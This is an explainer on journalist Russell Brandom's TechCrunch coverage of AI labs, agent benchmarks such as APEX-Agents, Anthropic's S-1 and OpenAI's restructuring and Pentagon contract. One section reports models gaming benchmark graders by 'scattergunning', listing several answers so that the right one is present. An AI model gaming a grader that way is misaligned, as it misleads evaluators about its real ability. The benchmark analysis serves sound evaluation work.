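# Russell Brandom's TechCrunch reporting on AI companies and AI agents

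## Who is Russell Brandom, and what does he do at TechCrunch?

Russell Brandom is the AI editor of TechCrunch, an American news site that covers technology companies and their investors. He joined in mid-2025, and his subjects include OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors, the AI agents they build, and the industry's funding. He previously spent ten years at The Verge, where he became policy editor, and then worked as US technology editor of Rest of World. This account is based on independent reports and source documents, not on the full text of his articles.

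### Career

Brandom graduated from Yale, interned at BuzzFeed and was a staff writer at UrbanDaddy, a lifestyle site. He was a senior reporter at The Verge, which covers consumer technology, until he became its policy editor in September 2018, according to Talking Biz News, which tracks hirings and departures in business journalism.

His reporting in those years dealt mostly with law and regulators. The Benton Institute's *Russell Brandom* page summarizes his stories on Congress's repeal of privacy rules for internet providers, a fight in Illinois over a facial recognition law, and a Labor Department suit against Google over pay data. For one story, he went through public comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. He reported more than 58,000 copies of one text opposing net neutrality rules,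 17,000 of them filed in the previous day. Some of the people whose names and addresses appeared on the comments said they had not written them.

Rest of World covers technology outside the West. When it hired Brandom, Talking Biz News described his job as leading coverage of how large American firms such as Apple, Amazon and Meta operate there. He also wrote *Exporter*, a weekly newsletter on the same theme. *Rest of World's Brandom to write new tech newsletter* (Ahmed, 2023) announced that it would launch that June. During this period, he was also an external evaluator for the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech Fellowship, according to the council's *Russell Brandom* page.

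*Rest of World tech editor Brandom departs* (Roush, 2024) reported that Brandom left Rest of World in October 2024. He seems not to have gone straight to TechCrunch, since someone else was AI editor there until the following summer. On 6 June 2025, *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch* (Roush, 2025) reported that Kyle Wiggers would leave the next week for a job in communications. Six days later, TechCrunch was advertising for his successor.

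Brandom was probably writing for TechCrunch some weeks before Talking Biz News announced his hiring. A headline index of his journalism lists his first TechCrunch item in July 2025, which does not fit a 2024 start. The hiring notice is undated, but its place in a newest-first list of the site's TechCrunch items puts it between 6 August and 31 October 2025. In that list, on the page headed Talking Biz News' *TechCrunch seeks a senior reporter in San Francisco*, the notice is directly above Roush's *Ex-TechCrunch staffers join defense tech startup* (2025), published on 6 August. Four places higher is Roush's *Zeff departs TechCrunch for new opportunity* (2025), published on 31 October.

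TechCrunch's job advertisement suggests that its AI editor is primarily a reporter. Roush (2025) used the title of editor in the headline, *TechCrunch seeks an AI editor*, but TechCrunch's own text called the post "Senior AI Reporter". The duties were daily reporting, features, finding exclusives, and contributing to video and events. TechCrunch wanted someone who understood the underlying technology and could advise colleagues while chasing breaking news.

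Brandom has never been the only TechCrunch reporter covering AI. *TechCrunch's Bellan moves to AI beat* (Roush, 2025) noted that Rebecca Bellan, a senior reporter who had started at TechCrunch covering transportation, moved to AI in June 2025. Max Zeff also covered AI until he left that October. A claim that "TechCrunch reported" something about AI may therefore not refer to Brandom's work, and only a byline or an independent report that names him can confirm that it does.

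### The terms of the beat

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. Its main product is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies use to build many of their own products. For example, a start-up that sells an AI tool to law firms may rent a model from a frontier lab instead of training one.

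Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks, grading its attempts with a scoring rule, and adjusting it towards the attempts that scored well. A benchmark also uses tasks and a scoring rule, but it keeps the tasks fixed so that readers can compare different models' scores.

In this report, an "agent" is an AI system that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. This is close to the definition that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on, "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a program that runs code. It writes a request to use one of the tools, then ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which selects the next step. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished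 or the software stops it.

In October 2025, OpenAI's press pack for its developer conference defined an agent more loosely, as a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user. Willison complained, with some justification, that this made the term less clear. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how the system works, so a script that pays the same bill every month might qualify. The difference matters to reporters, including Brandom, who write about whether agents work, because a company can meet the loose definition years before it meets the strict one.

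### News, analysis and interviews

Brandom's work takes three forms, and some can reveal more of what he thinks than others. A short news report mostly relays other people's claims, such as a company's announcement, a complaint filed in court or a figure confirmed by an investor. He still uses his judgement in choosing what to include and what to qualify. When he covered the Labor Department's suit against Google, for instance, he pointed out that the department had accused the company only of withholding records that an audit required, not of discrimination. That is careful reporting, but it doesn't show whether he thought Google was in the right.

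Analysis under Brandom's own name is different because he is making the argument himself, so readers can hold him to it. After the House joined the Senate in voting to repeal the privacy rules for internet providers, he argued in The Verge that the immediate effect would be hard to see and that the vote opened the way to a much larger change in how the government policed the web. The clearest equivalent at TechCrunch is his five-level scale from January 2026, on which he rated how hard AI labs were trying to make money.

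A recorded interview falls somewhere between the two. The guest makes the claims, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to the interviewer, even when he doesn't challenge them. The interviewer chooses the questions, which can show what he finds interesting or doubtful, though interviewers often ask questions whose premises they don't accept, just to get an answer.

### On the *Equity* podcast

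Bellan, Korosec and colleagues discuss start-ups and venture capital every Wednesday and Friday on *Equity*, TechCrunch's main podcast. Brandom is an occasional interviewer or panellist rather than a regular host, so the show's forecasts are not necessarily his. He was not on the episode that closed 2025, in which four of his colleagues judged that AI agents had fallen short of the hype that year but would probably live up to it in 2026.

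Brandom interviewed Marc Manara, OpenAI's head of startups, at Disrupt, TechCrunch's annual conference. The interview came out on 12 November 2025 as *What startups are building next, according to OpenAI's Head of Startups*. Its premise was that many people think of OpenAI as the ChatGPT company and of rivals such as Anthropic and Cohere as the ones pursuing business customers. Manara disputed this. He said that "AI-native" companies, those built around AI from the start, were reaching $200 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of their subscriptions at the current rate), and that product cycles had shrunk from two-week sprints to single days.

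The conversation also covered how this speed affects the way a start-up organises its engineers, companies that were customising models for specific tasks in healthcare and finance, and where companies had not yet fully adopted AI. Longer tasks that a system carries out on its own were still the next challenge for the models and the start-ups that depend on them.

Manara had a commercial interest in most of this, since start-ups that grow quickly on OpenAI's models are OpenAI's customers. The revenue figure is plausible. Two weeks later, TechCrunch's *Equity* cited Lovable, a Nordic AI company that had reached $200 million in revenue within 12 months of launching, but one example doesn't show how common such growth is. The claim about one-day cycles is harder to assess, because a team that releases small changes every day may still take months to decide what to build.

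Manara's emphasis had changed by August 2026, when he told Agarwal (2026), in *Why OpenAI's Mark Manara thinks AI start-ups need new moats*, that start-ups had at first spent much of their effort on scaffolding, the extra software that makes up for a model's weaknesses. As models became more capable and cheaper, he argued, the advantage was moving from clever prompting and engineering workarounds to speed, execution and distribution. He also repeated the advice of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that founders should be excited by new models rather than worried. This advice is convenient for OpenAI, which releases new models, but it follows from Manara's argument. If each release makes some of a start-up's technical work unnecessary, that work is a poor basis for a business.

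Brandom's other guest that season, Conor McGinn, came from well outside the frontier labs. He is co-founder and chief executive of Akara, which uses thermal sensors and AI to track activity in operating rooms. The episode, *Why the operating room is ripe for AI, according to Akara*, came out in late December 2025. It opened with the claim that hospitals lose two to four hours of operating-room time every day to manual scheduling, poor coordination and guesswork about when a room will be ready for the next patient. Akara started with cleaning robots before turning to sensing, and it now invites comparison with air traffic control.

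The chapter list that Bellan and colleagues published with the episode gives some idea of how Brandom ran the conversation. It started with the problem, then moved to the difficulty of selling to cautious hospitals, the sensors, and "edge AI", which processes data on or near the device rather than in a distant data centre. McGinn explained how vetting by Britain's National Health Service had helped the company get into American hospitals. They spent almost five minutes on the AI "under the hood", longer than on any earlier topic, before turning to privacy and McGinn's view that medical robotics is held back by a lack of infrastructure, not a lack of better robots.

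Several claims in the podcast summary should be treated with more caution. TechCrunch stated the lost hours as fact without specifying whether they were per room or per hospital, which makes a large difference in a hospital with twenty rooms. The show also gave as a reason to automate that 40% of the nursing workforce could leave within five years, but "could" leaves open how many will. The privacy argument is stronger, since a thermal image does not show a face the way ordinary video does. It can still record how long a surgical team took, though, and the team may care who sees that.

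On two other occasions, Brandom gave his own opinion. On 7 November 2025, he joined Kirsten Korosec and Anthony Ha to discuss a joint venture between OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank to sell AI tools to businesses in Japan. SoftBank was already a major investor in OpenAI, and the three discussed the suspicion that such deals move money in circles without creating much value.

The second was a bonus episode on 12 June 2026, the day SpaceX went public. Sean O'Kane, a senior reporter, reversed their usual roles and called Brandom to ask what the offering meant. Brandom, an AI editor, was a reasonable person to ask because Elon Musk had merged SpaceX with xAI, his AI company, earlier in the year. According to TechCrunch's *Equity*, the two discussed the $2 trillion valuation, Musk's new position as the world's first trillionaire, and the consequences for Anthropic and OpenAI.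 Roytburg (2026), in *Astronaut costumes, teenage crypto millionaires, and a $300 million bet*, independently reported that the offering was the largest ever and had made Musk a trillionaire.

How SpaceX's public offering would affect the two labs was a matter of judgement. Early in 2026, TechCrunch had raised the possibility that a successful offering would set off a run of others, including OpenAI's. At the time, a private share sale valued SpaceX at $800 billion, and its public value was rumoured to be $1.5 trillion. By June, SpaceX had successfully gone public at a higher valuation than rumoured, and O'Kane wanted Brandom to talk about the offerings that might follow.

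## What has he reported about AI agents, and has it held up?

A headline index of Brandom's journalism lists three TechCrunch stories that bear on agents. In November 2025 he covered longer conversations in Claude, Anthropic's app; in January 2026, Meta's plans for shopping agents; and in March 2026, OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.4, a foundation model. Whether the stories have held up depends on what each company was offering. Claude users could try the longer conversations themselves, Meta's shopping agents were only a plan, and outsiders went on to measure GPT-5.4's abilities.

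### The product launches

Longer conversations matter to agents as well as to people who chat a lot. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its "context window", and an agent fills it quickly because the files it opens go into it. One remedy is for the software to summarise older material. The software in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) did this once the window was 70% full, while keeping the last ten messages. The agent can then continue working, but the summary may omit a detail it needs later, so a longer conversation isn't proof of a better memory.

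A report of Meta's plans can be accurate even if the shopping agents turn out badly. The term "shopping agent" covers very different products, and one that suggests shoes is much easier to build than one that compares sellers, pays, and arranges refunds. The closest measure of the harder kind is probably τ³-Banking, a benchmark of customer-support tasks from the company Sierra AI. To resolve a disputed payment, for example, an agent has to apply the right rules from 700 linked policy documents, and the scoring checks what happened to the account. The best score in mid-November 2026 was 59.8%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards from a company that also sells training data. A shop whose agent mishandled two in five requests would still need many human staff.

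GPT-5.4 has the clearest record, but it is uneven. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture for his doctorate, said the solution was from "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of the most elegant proofs. GPT-5.4 did far worse at law. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, built a benchmark of 1,749 legal tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 1.2% of them, according to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*. The two results come from different versions of the model, but that probably explains little of the difference.

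OpenAI has since released more capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These are the company's own figures, the times come from simulations, and the test does not measure whether a model gives sound professional advice.

### A benchmark of office work

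Mercor published the APEX-Agents benchmark in January 2026, two months before GPT-5.4 came out. It tests whether agents can do the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The results measure what agents could do while Brandom was writing about them. TechInformed's report on the results cited a TechCrunch interview with Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, but that doesn't show that Brandom was the interviewer.

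Mercor's experts began by acting out consulting, banking and legal projects. Each team spent five to ten days on an assignment, with one expert as the customer and the others in roles such as partner or analyst. They sent emails, did research and produced the spreadsheets and slide decks that a real project would need. The result was 33 "worlds" with an average of 166 files each. The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 per profession, that an agent could complete using only the files and software in one world. Vidgen and colleagues turned web search off to keep the results reproducible.

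One of the shorter tasks asks for the price-to-earnings ratio of KVUE, the stock-market symbol of the consumer health company Kenvue. The agent must take the implied share price from a valuation model and the diluted earnings per share from annual accounts dated 23 December 2025:

P/E ratio = implied share price ÷ diluted earnings per share

To do this, the agent opens the valuation spreadsheet and finds the implied price, which is the value per share that its forecasts suggest. It then opens the correct accounts and finds earnings per share, counting shares the company may yet issue. It divides the price by the earnings, so with invented figures of $21.00 and $0.75, it would reply 28.00. The division is easy. The agent is more likely to go wrong by using the market price or another year's earnings, and either mistake would produce an answer that looks just as professional.

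For each task, experts wrote between one and ten true-or-false criteria, about four on average. A separate model judged each criterion, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The judge matched human graders on 98.5% of 747 test judgements. It was Gemini 3 Flash, which also came top of the ranking, so Vidgen and colleagues checked for favouritism. They found that it had wrongly passed its own work on one criterion out of 84, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

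Each agent tried each task eight times. The main score, Pass@1, averages the success rates on the 480 tasks, so a task that an agent passed twice in eight attempts counts as 0.25. Pass@8 is the share of tasks that it passed at least once, and Pass^8 is the share that it passed every time. The four leading models scored as follows:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
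| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |

The inconsistency may be worse for an employer than the low average. GPT-5.2 completed 40% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so one success at a task was weak evidence that it would succeed on the next try.

The ranking may be unfair to some models. Experts writing the tasks could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise them based on the output. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which took the first two places, were not used this way, so part of their lead may come from experts having made tasks harder for the other three. There is also no human score to compare with the 24%. Experts who had not seen the tasks before did 96 of them from scratch, but Vidgen and colleagues reported how long they took (1.37 hours on average), not how often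 they passed.

Mercor also has a commercial interest in the results, because it licenses training data made by the same network of experts. A low score draws attention to a problem that its products address. In February, *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reported that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks had doubled an open-source model's score. With almost 2,000, a model from the company Applied Compute had reached the top of the legal ranking. Mercor had supplied both the training data and the test. The tasks could still be realistic, but some of the gain could come from learning how Mercor's experts write and grade a task, which would be less useful in an actual law firm.

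### How the scores have changed

Mercor reported that by mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2% on APEX-Agents and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 80.1%. Agents had gone from failing most of these tasks to passing most of them. But Mercor had changed the benchmark in the meantime, so the rise from 24% may overstate or understate their progress.

The main reason for the change was that models were raising their scores by hedging, which *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) called "scattergunning". The criteria checked only whether the correct information was present, so an agent that couldn't determine which earnings figure to use might give a ratio for each and still pass, whereas an analyst who did that would be leaving the boss to work out which one was right.

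In the September version, Mercor told agents not to hedge and used a new judge that gave hedged answers no credit. The new judge was also stricter in general, wrongly failing 8.0% of the criteria that answers had met, up from 5.3%. But Mercor also cut the benchmark to 240 tasks and added clarifying information to the files, which it says raised scores overall. Claude Fable 5.1 initially led that version with 68.6%. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* later listed that score in the same ranking as Gemini 4 Argon's 82.4%, so the two scores seem comparable. The improvement between September and November is large for about two months.

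Results from other testers are lower. In Artificial Analysis' independent version, the *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, Qwen4 Max led with 59.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash came second with 47.1%. No Gemini 4 model was in the top three, which suggests that the two rankings cover different models. Testers also use different set-ups. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which compares ways to give agents their tools, warned against comparing its absolute scores with Mercor's, because Mercor lets models reason for as long as they can and uses newer software. Even so, 59.1% is more than double January's best score, and different set-ups are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

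Reliability was still a weakness in September. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts. Results depended heavily on whether an agent looked for information missing from the task. Every model's instructions included a note that relevant details might be in the project's emails and other files. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched those communications in 93.1% of its runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, even though its results improved significantly when it did.

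Consulting was the hardest of the three professions in January, with a best score of 22.7%, but by November law was the hardest. The best scores were then 95.3% in consulting, 86.9% in banking and 76.7% in law, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. Gemini 4 Argon, which had the top law score, scored only 27.4% on Harvey's legal tasks, though no model scored higher. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* says these tasks require an agent to work through a full client matter, decide which documents are important, and write a finished memo, filing or marked-up contract. In the original APEX-Agents, 422 of the 480 tasks required only a message.

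All-or-nothing grading may widen the difference. If an agent meets each criterion 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will pass a task with four criteria 66% of the time (0.9⁴) but a task with twenty only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An agent could therefore score 27.4% even if many of its memos were mostly right. A lawyer still might not be able to use them, since one wrong clause may ruin a contract.

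### Why agents improve faster at some work

The way labs train models may explain the contrast between GPT-5.4's mathematics and its legal work. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Suppose a model is learning to fix a bug. It writes a hundred versions of the program, ordinary software runs each one against a set of tests, and training adjusts the model towards whatever it did in the versions that passed. The lab can repeat this as often as it can afford, without anyone having to judge the results.

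Now suppose the model is learning to write a persuasive email. No test can immediately show whether the email persuaded the reader. A reply may take a week and depend partly on the reader's mood, and human graders are slow, expensive and prone to disagree. The lab can still train the model, but it has fewer scores to use and less reason to trust them.

The idea was circulating well before GPT-5.4. A passage Willison (2025) posted on his blog in April argued that reinforcement learning works only where a reward can be attached to the result. Until recently, that had meant mathematics, logic and code, but it had begun to include factual questions that take several searches to answer. The passage advised businesses in other fields to start collecting their own data.

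There is some evidence for this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It found no comparable acceleration on another measure, WeirdML V2, where models had no external tools, a set-up that labs had not emphasised in recent training. That fits the explanation, but the test had only about a year of data from before the current type of model, so it could have missed a real change.

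The best-known measure of agents' progress has a similar limitation, because it rests on software tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined this measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper from the research group METR. The horizon is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticised people for treating the measure as a forecast for office work in general.

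Evidence from early 2026 gave that criticism some support. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR needed new tasks because models had progressed rapidly and most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Yet no model passed even a quarter of the tasks in APEX-Agents, which experts expected to take less than two hours on average. Task length is evidently a poor guide to difficulty for an agent when the type of work changes.

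A strong objection is that people can build graders for work that takes judgement to assess, and an entire industry is trying to. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Mercor's criteria turn a consultant's judgement into a list that another model can use to mark work, and its February results suggest that training on such lists works.

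Some examples are weaker than they look because their tasks have right or wrong answers. In *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt (2025) used reinforcement learning to turn a small open model into an email assistant. It reached 96% accuracy, against 90% for OpenAI's o3, for about $80 of computing time and a week of an engineer's work. But its job was to search email, and success at that is little evidence of skill at writing an email that changes someone's mind. Many APEX-Agents tasks are also of this kind. Calculating a price-to-earnings ratio may require judgement about which figures to use, but there is one correct value.

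Scattergunning is another difficulty, because a grader that checks whether the right answer is present will also reward an agent that includes several wrong ones. Mercor needed new instructions, revised tasks and a new judge to deal with that one trick. Software tests have loopholes too, but a criterion such as "the memo identifies the main risk" is much more open to dispute.

These difficulties have slowed progress on softer work but haven't stopped it. GPT-5.4 scored 1.2% on Harvey's legal tasks. By November, about eight months after its launch, the leading score was more than twenty times that.

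## How has he covered the labs' money, leadership and safety claims?

Brandom's five-level scale of January 2026 rates how hard an AI lab is trying to make money, so a lab can rate highly while losing billions of dollars. The technology site Futurism discussed the scale on 31 January and concluded much more broadly that AI companies are not really trying to make money. The scale doesn't support that conclusion, because five levels would have little point if every lab belonged on the lowest.

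### Effort and profit

Brandom's scale rates how hard a lab is trying to make money, not how much profit it makes. Suppose a lab has raised $3 billion, has no product, and spends $100 million a year on research. At 4% interest, its savings earn $120 million, so it reports a profit of $20 million without trying to sell anything. A second lab has a large sales team and sells $10 billion of subscriptions, but it loses $2 billion because it spends $12 billion, mostly on computing. The second lab would rate higher on Brandom's scale because it is trying harder to make money.

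Al-Sibai had argued earlier in Futurism, in *The AI Industry Is Still Light-Years From Making a Profit, Experts Warn*, that AI companies had not worked out how to be profitable and possibly never would. That claim is about results, so it could be true even of a company trying as hard as it could to make a profit.

A company may sell below cost now because it expects its costs to fall or its sales to catch up. The best defence of Futurism's reading is that such a company is using investors' money to buy growth, so it isn't trying to make money in the ordinary sense. To tell the difference, a reporter has to look at what the company does. Its prices, signed contracts and sales staff are better evidence that it is trying to make money than a founder's plan to get rich, which is easy to announce.

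### Anthropic's accounts

Much of this evidence comes from the S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, the document an American company publishes before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

The computing figures are more useful for testing Futurism's reading. In the last quarter of 2025, just before Brandom published his scale, Anthropic's revenue was less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that two quarters later the company had $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in computing costs, or about $2.07 per dollar. Anthropic was already trying to make money before this improvement. In September 2025, 950 businesses were each paying it more than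 $100,000 a year, and by the time of the filing there were 11,900. Judging its effort by its profits would have led to different conclusions within six months, although it was selling to businesses throughout.

Whether Anthropic is now profitable depends on the measure:

| Measure, first half of 2026 | Result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | −$80.7 billion | Includes a $72.4 billion charge for convertible notes |
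| Operating result | −$693 million | Includes the cost of paying staff in shares |
| Adjusted operating result | +$1.6 billion | Leaves out share-based pay and non-cash donations |
| Free cash flow | +$3.45 billion | Cash from operations, minus $482 million of capital spending |

The huge net loss comes mainly from an accounting rule for convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 million, and the shares that the note would buy rise in value to $500 million. The company then owes something worth $400 million more, so it records a loss of that amount, even though it has paid nothing. Anthropic's loss therefore grew as its prospects looked better.

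Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismissed the loss for this reason and called Anthropic profitable. He was right to dismiss it, but "profitable" is too generous. The adjusted figure leaves out about $2.3 billion of costs, largely the shares that Anthropic gives its employees. Giving out shares uses no cash, but it reduces the other shareholders' stake in the company. With those costs included, Anthropic made a small operating loss, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier.

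The larger doubt is about Anthropic's future spending. It has signed seven contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion, and Tully calculated that it can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. This is more than nine years of revenue at the second-quarter rate. Anthropic doesn't have to pay it all at once, and its revenue has been growing very quickly, but it has to pay whether or not customers use the capacity. Mowshowitz put the total commitments at roughly $800 billion and thought Anthropic would need still more.

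Anthropic's revenue is less certain than these costs. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. The company warned investors that it expected its losses to continue.

Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion in November, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price. Brandom had discussed the effect of SpaceX's offering on Anthropic on *Equity*. That offering evidently hadn't exhausted investors' demand for such large share sales.

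Anthropic's accounts are strong evidence against the claim that AI companies in general aren't trying to make money. But they can't show how hard the other labs are trying, and Futurism's description might still fit a lab that hasn't released a product.

### Changes at Anthropic and xAI

A headline index lists Brandom as the author of stories on two leadership changes. The first was in October 2025, when Rahul Patil, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at Anthropic. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, who became chief architect. Patil took charge of computing and infrastructure, while McCandlish continued to work on training models.

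The filing a year later made it easier to see why Anthropic, whose largest expense is computing, wanted someone with Patil's experience. Until recently, partners such as Microsoft bought the chips and other equipment, which make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, and Anthropic rented the capacity. Tully reported that in some cases Anthropic will now buy the chips itself and put them in centres that other companies operate. This could be cheaper over several years, but Anthropic would be left with the equipment if demand fell or better chips came out.

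The appointment didn't change who controls Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have most of the power through a special class of shares. Mowshowitz read the filing to mean that the founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help keep it to its mission. The trust would take over once enough founders had left, so a founder's departure could affect how Anthropic is run much more than the hiring of a senior executive.

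The second story, in February 2026, covered departures from xAI's founding team. Co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left that month, shortly after SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February. The timing doesn't show that the takeover caused them to leave. Founders may leave after a takeover because they disagree with the new owner, or because they have become rich and want to do something else.

Musk remained in charge of xAI as it became SpaceXAI and later SpaceX Super Intelligence, but people from outside the founding team now hold two of its most senior jobs. Its president, Michael Nicolls, came from SpaceX's satellite internet business. Its chief product officer, Michael Truell, co-founded the coding-tool company Cursor, which is now a subsidiary.

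The business they took on had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. SpaceX has since found another source of AI income as one of the companies that supply Anthropic with computing capacity. It can now profit from a competitor's success even if customers don't choose its own models.

### OpenAI's recapitalization

Brandom covered OpenAI's launch for The Verge long before he joined TechCrunch. His report, published on 11 December 2015, was headlined "Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit to stop AI from ruining the world". The podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 discussed the article about nine years later, when OpenAI was trying to free its business from the nonprofit's control.

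No independent report credits Brandom with TechCrunch's coverage of OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization. But the recapitalization determined the future of the nonprofit he had described ten years earlier, and it matters to any later story about OpenAI's finances.

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and added a business in 2019, mainly to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the business, and investors' returns were capped. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would make no difference if OpenAI was a moderate success, but if it became one of the most valuable companies in history, most of the gains might go to the nonprofit.

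In September 2024, news broke that Sam Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI's business and take shares worth billions of dollars. Two months later, OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to raise the capital it needed, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. SoftBank later agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, half of which depended on the restructuring.

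OpenAI couldn't go ahead without considering the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it is based, because they oversee nonprofits. Researchers and other critics urged both officials in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, to make sure the nonprofit stayed in control. On 5 May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the two offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, as Lawfare recounted.

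Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, completed her review of OpenAI's recapitalisation on 28 October, after more than a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that she would not object. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* summarised the review's three aims as stopping the pursuit of profit from weakening the safety mission, keeping the nonprofit in control, and making sure the nonprofit was treated fairly.

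Under the new structure, the nonprofit is called the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This kind of company can make unlimited profits, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. OpenAI says the foundation and the business have the same mission.

The foundation began with about 26% of the business and Microsoft with about 27%. Both shares have since fallen, to 22.5% and 23.3%, probably because OpenAI has issued new shares to other investors. The foundation keeps control without a majority of the shares because it has a special right to appoint the business's directors. It can also dismiss them, though others can too.

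The attorneys general secured several conditions. The business's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety or security questions. The foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. OpenAI also promised to stay in California, where the state's attorney general can continue to supervise it.

Critics thought this was much better than the 2024 plan, but the nonprofit had given up a lot of potential money because investors' returns no longer have a cap. The foundation will receive extra shares if the business does very well, but these are unlikely to make up for losing the cap if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders hoped.

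The safety conditions are also hard to judge from outside. If the committee never stops a release, every model may have been safe enough, or its members may have been reluctant to delay an important product. Not For Private Gain argued that how OpenAI uses the structure might matter more than the structure's legal terms, and listed five signs to look for over the following year. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said he would watch the company closely.

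Microsoft also agreed to the deal and did well out of it. Transformer reported that OpenAI committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud computing. So, like Anthropic, OpenAI has to pay very large bills from revenue it has yet to earn.

### Safety claims and the Pentagon

Brandom also wrote for TechCrunch about AI companies' dealings with government while OpenAI was defending a new contract with the Pentagon. No independent account describes what he argued, or how he has treated any particular company's safety claims at TechCrunch.

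The contract shows how difficult such claims are to check. Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over military uses of Anthropic's models and mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI then agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology "for all lawful purposes". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the contract also referred to laws and policies limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the company could build its own technical limits.

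One of these limits was a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. When someone at the Pentagon sends the model a request, the classifier first checks whether it seems to break OpenAI's rules, and the system refuses if it does. This should catch an explicit request to spy on Americans. It would probably have more trouble with a request to summarise 500 messages, because the text might not reveal whose messages they were or how the government had obtained them.

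OpenAI changed the contract within days. In a memo that Fortune (2026) quoted on 3 March, Altman admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Under the new wording, the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. That was an improvement, but much depends on the word "intentionally". An agency spying on a foreigner may also collect the messages of an American who writes to the foreigner, and it could say that it had not intended to.

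Outsiders couldn't settle the question by reading the contract, because OpenAI had released only short extracts. The Intercept (2026) asked for the specific language, and a spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier statements. The Intercept concluded that the public was being asked to trust Altman and the government. It disclosed that it was in a legal dispute with OpenAI over copyright, but its complaint about the missing text was fair.

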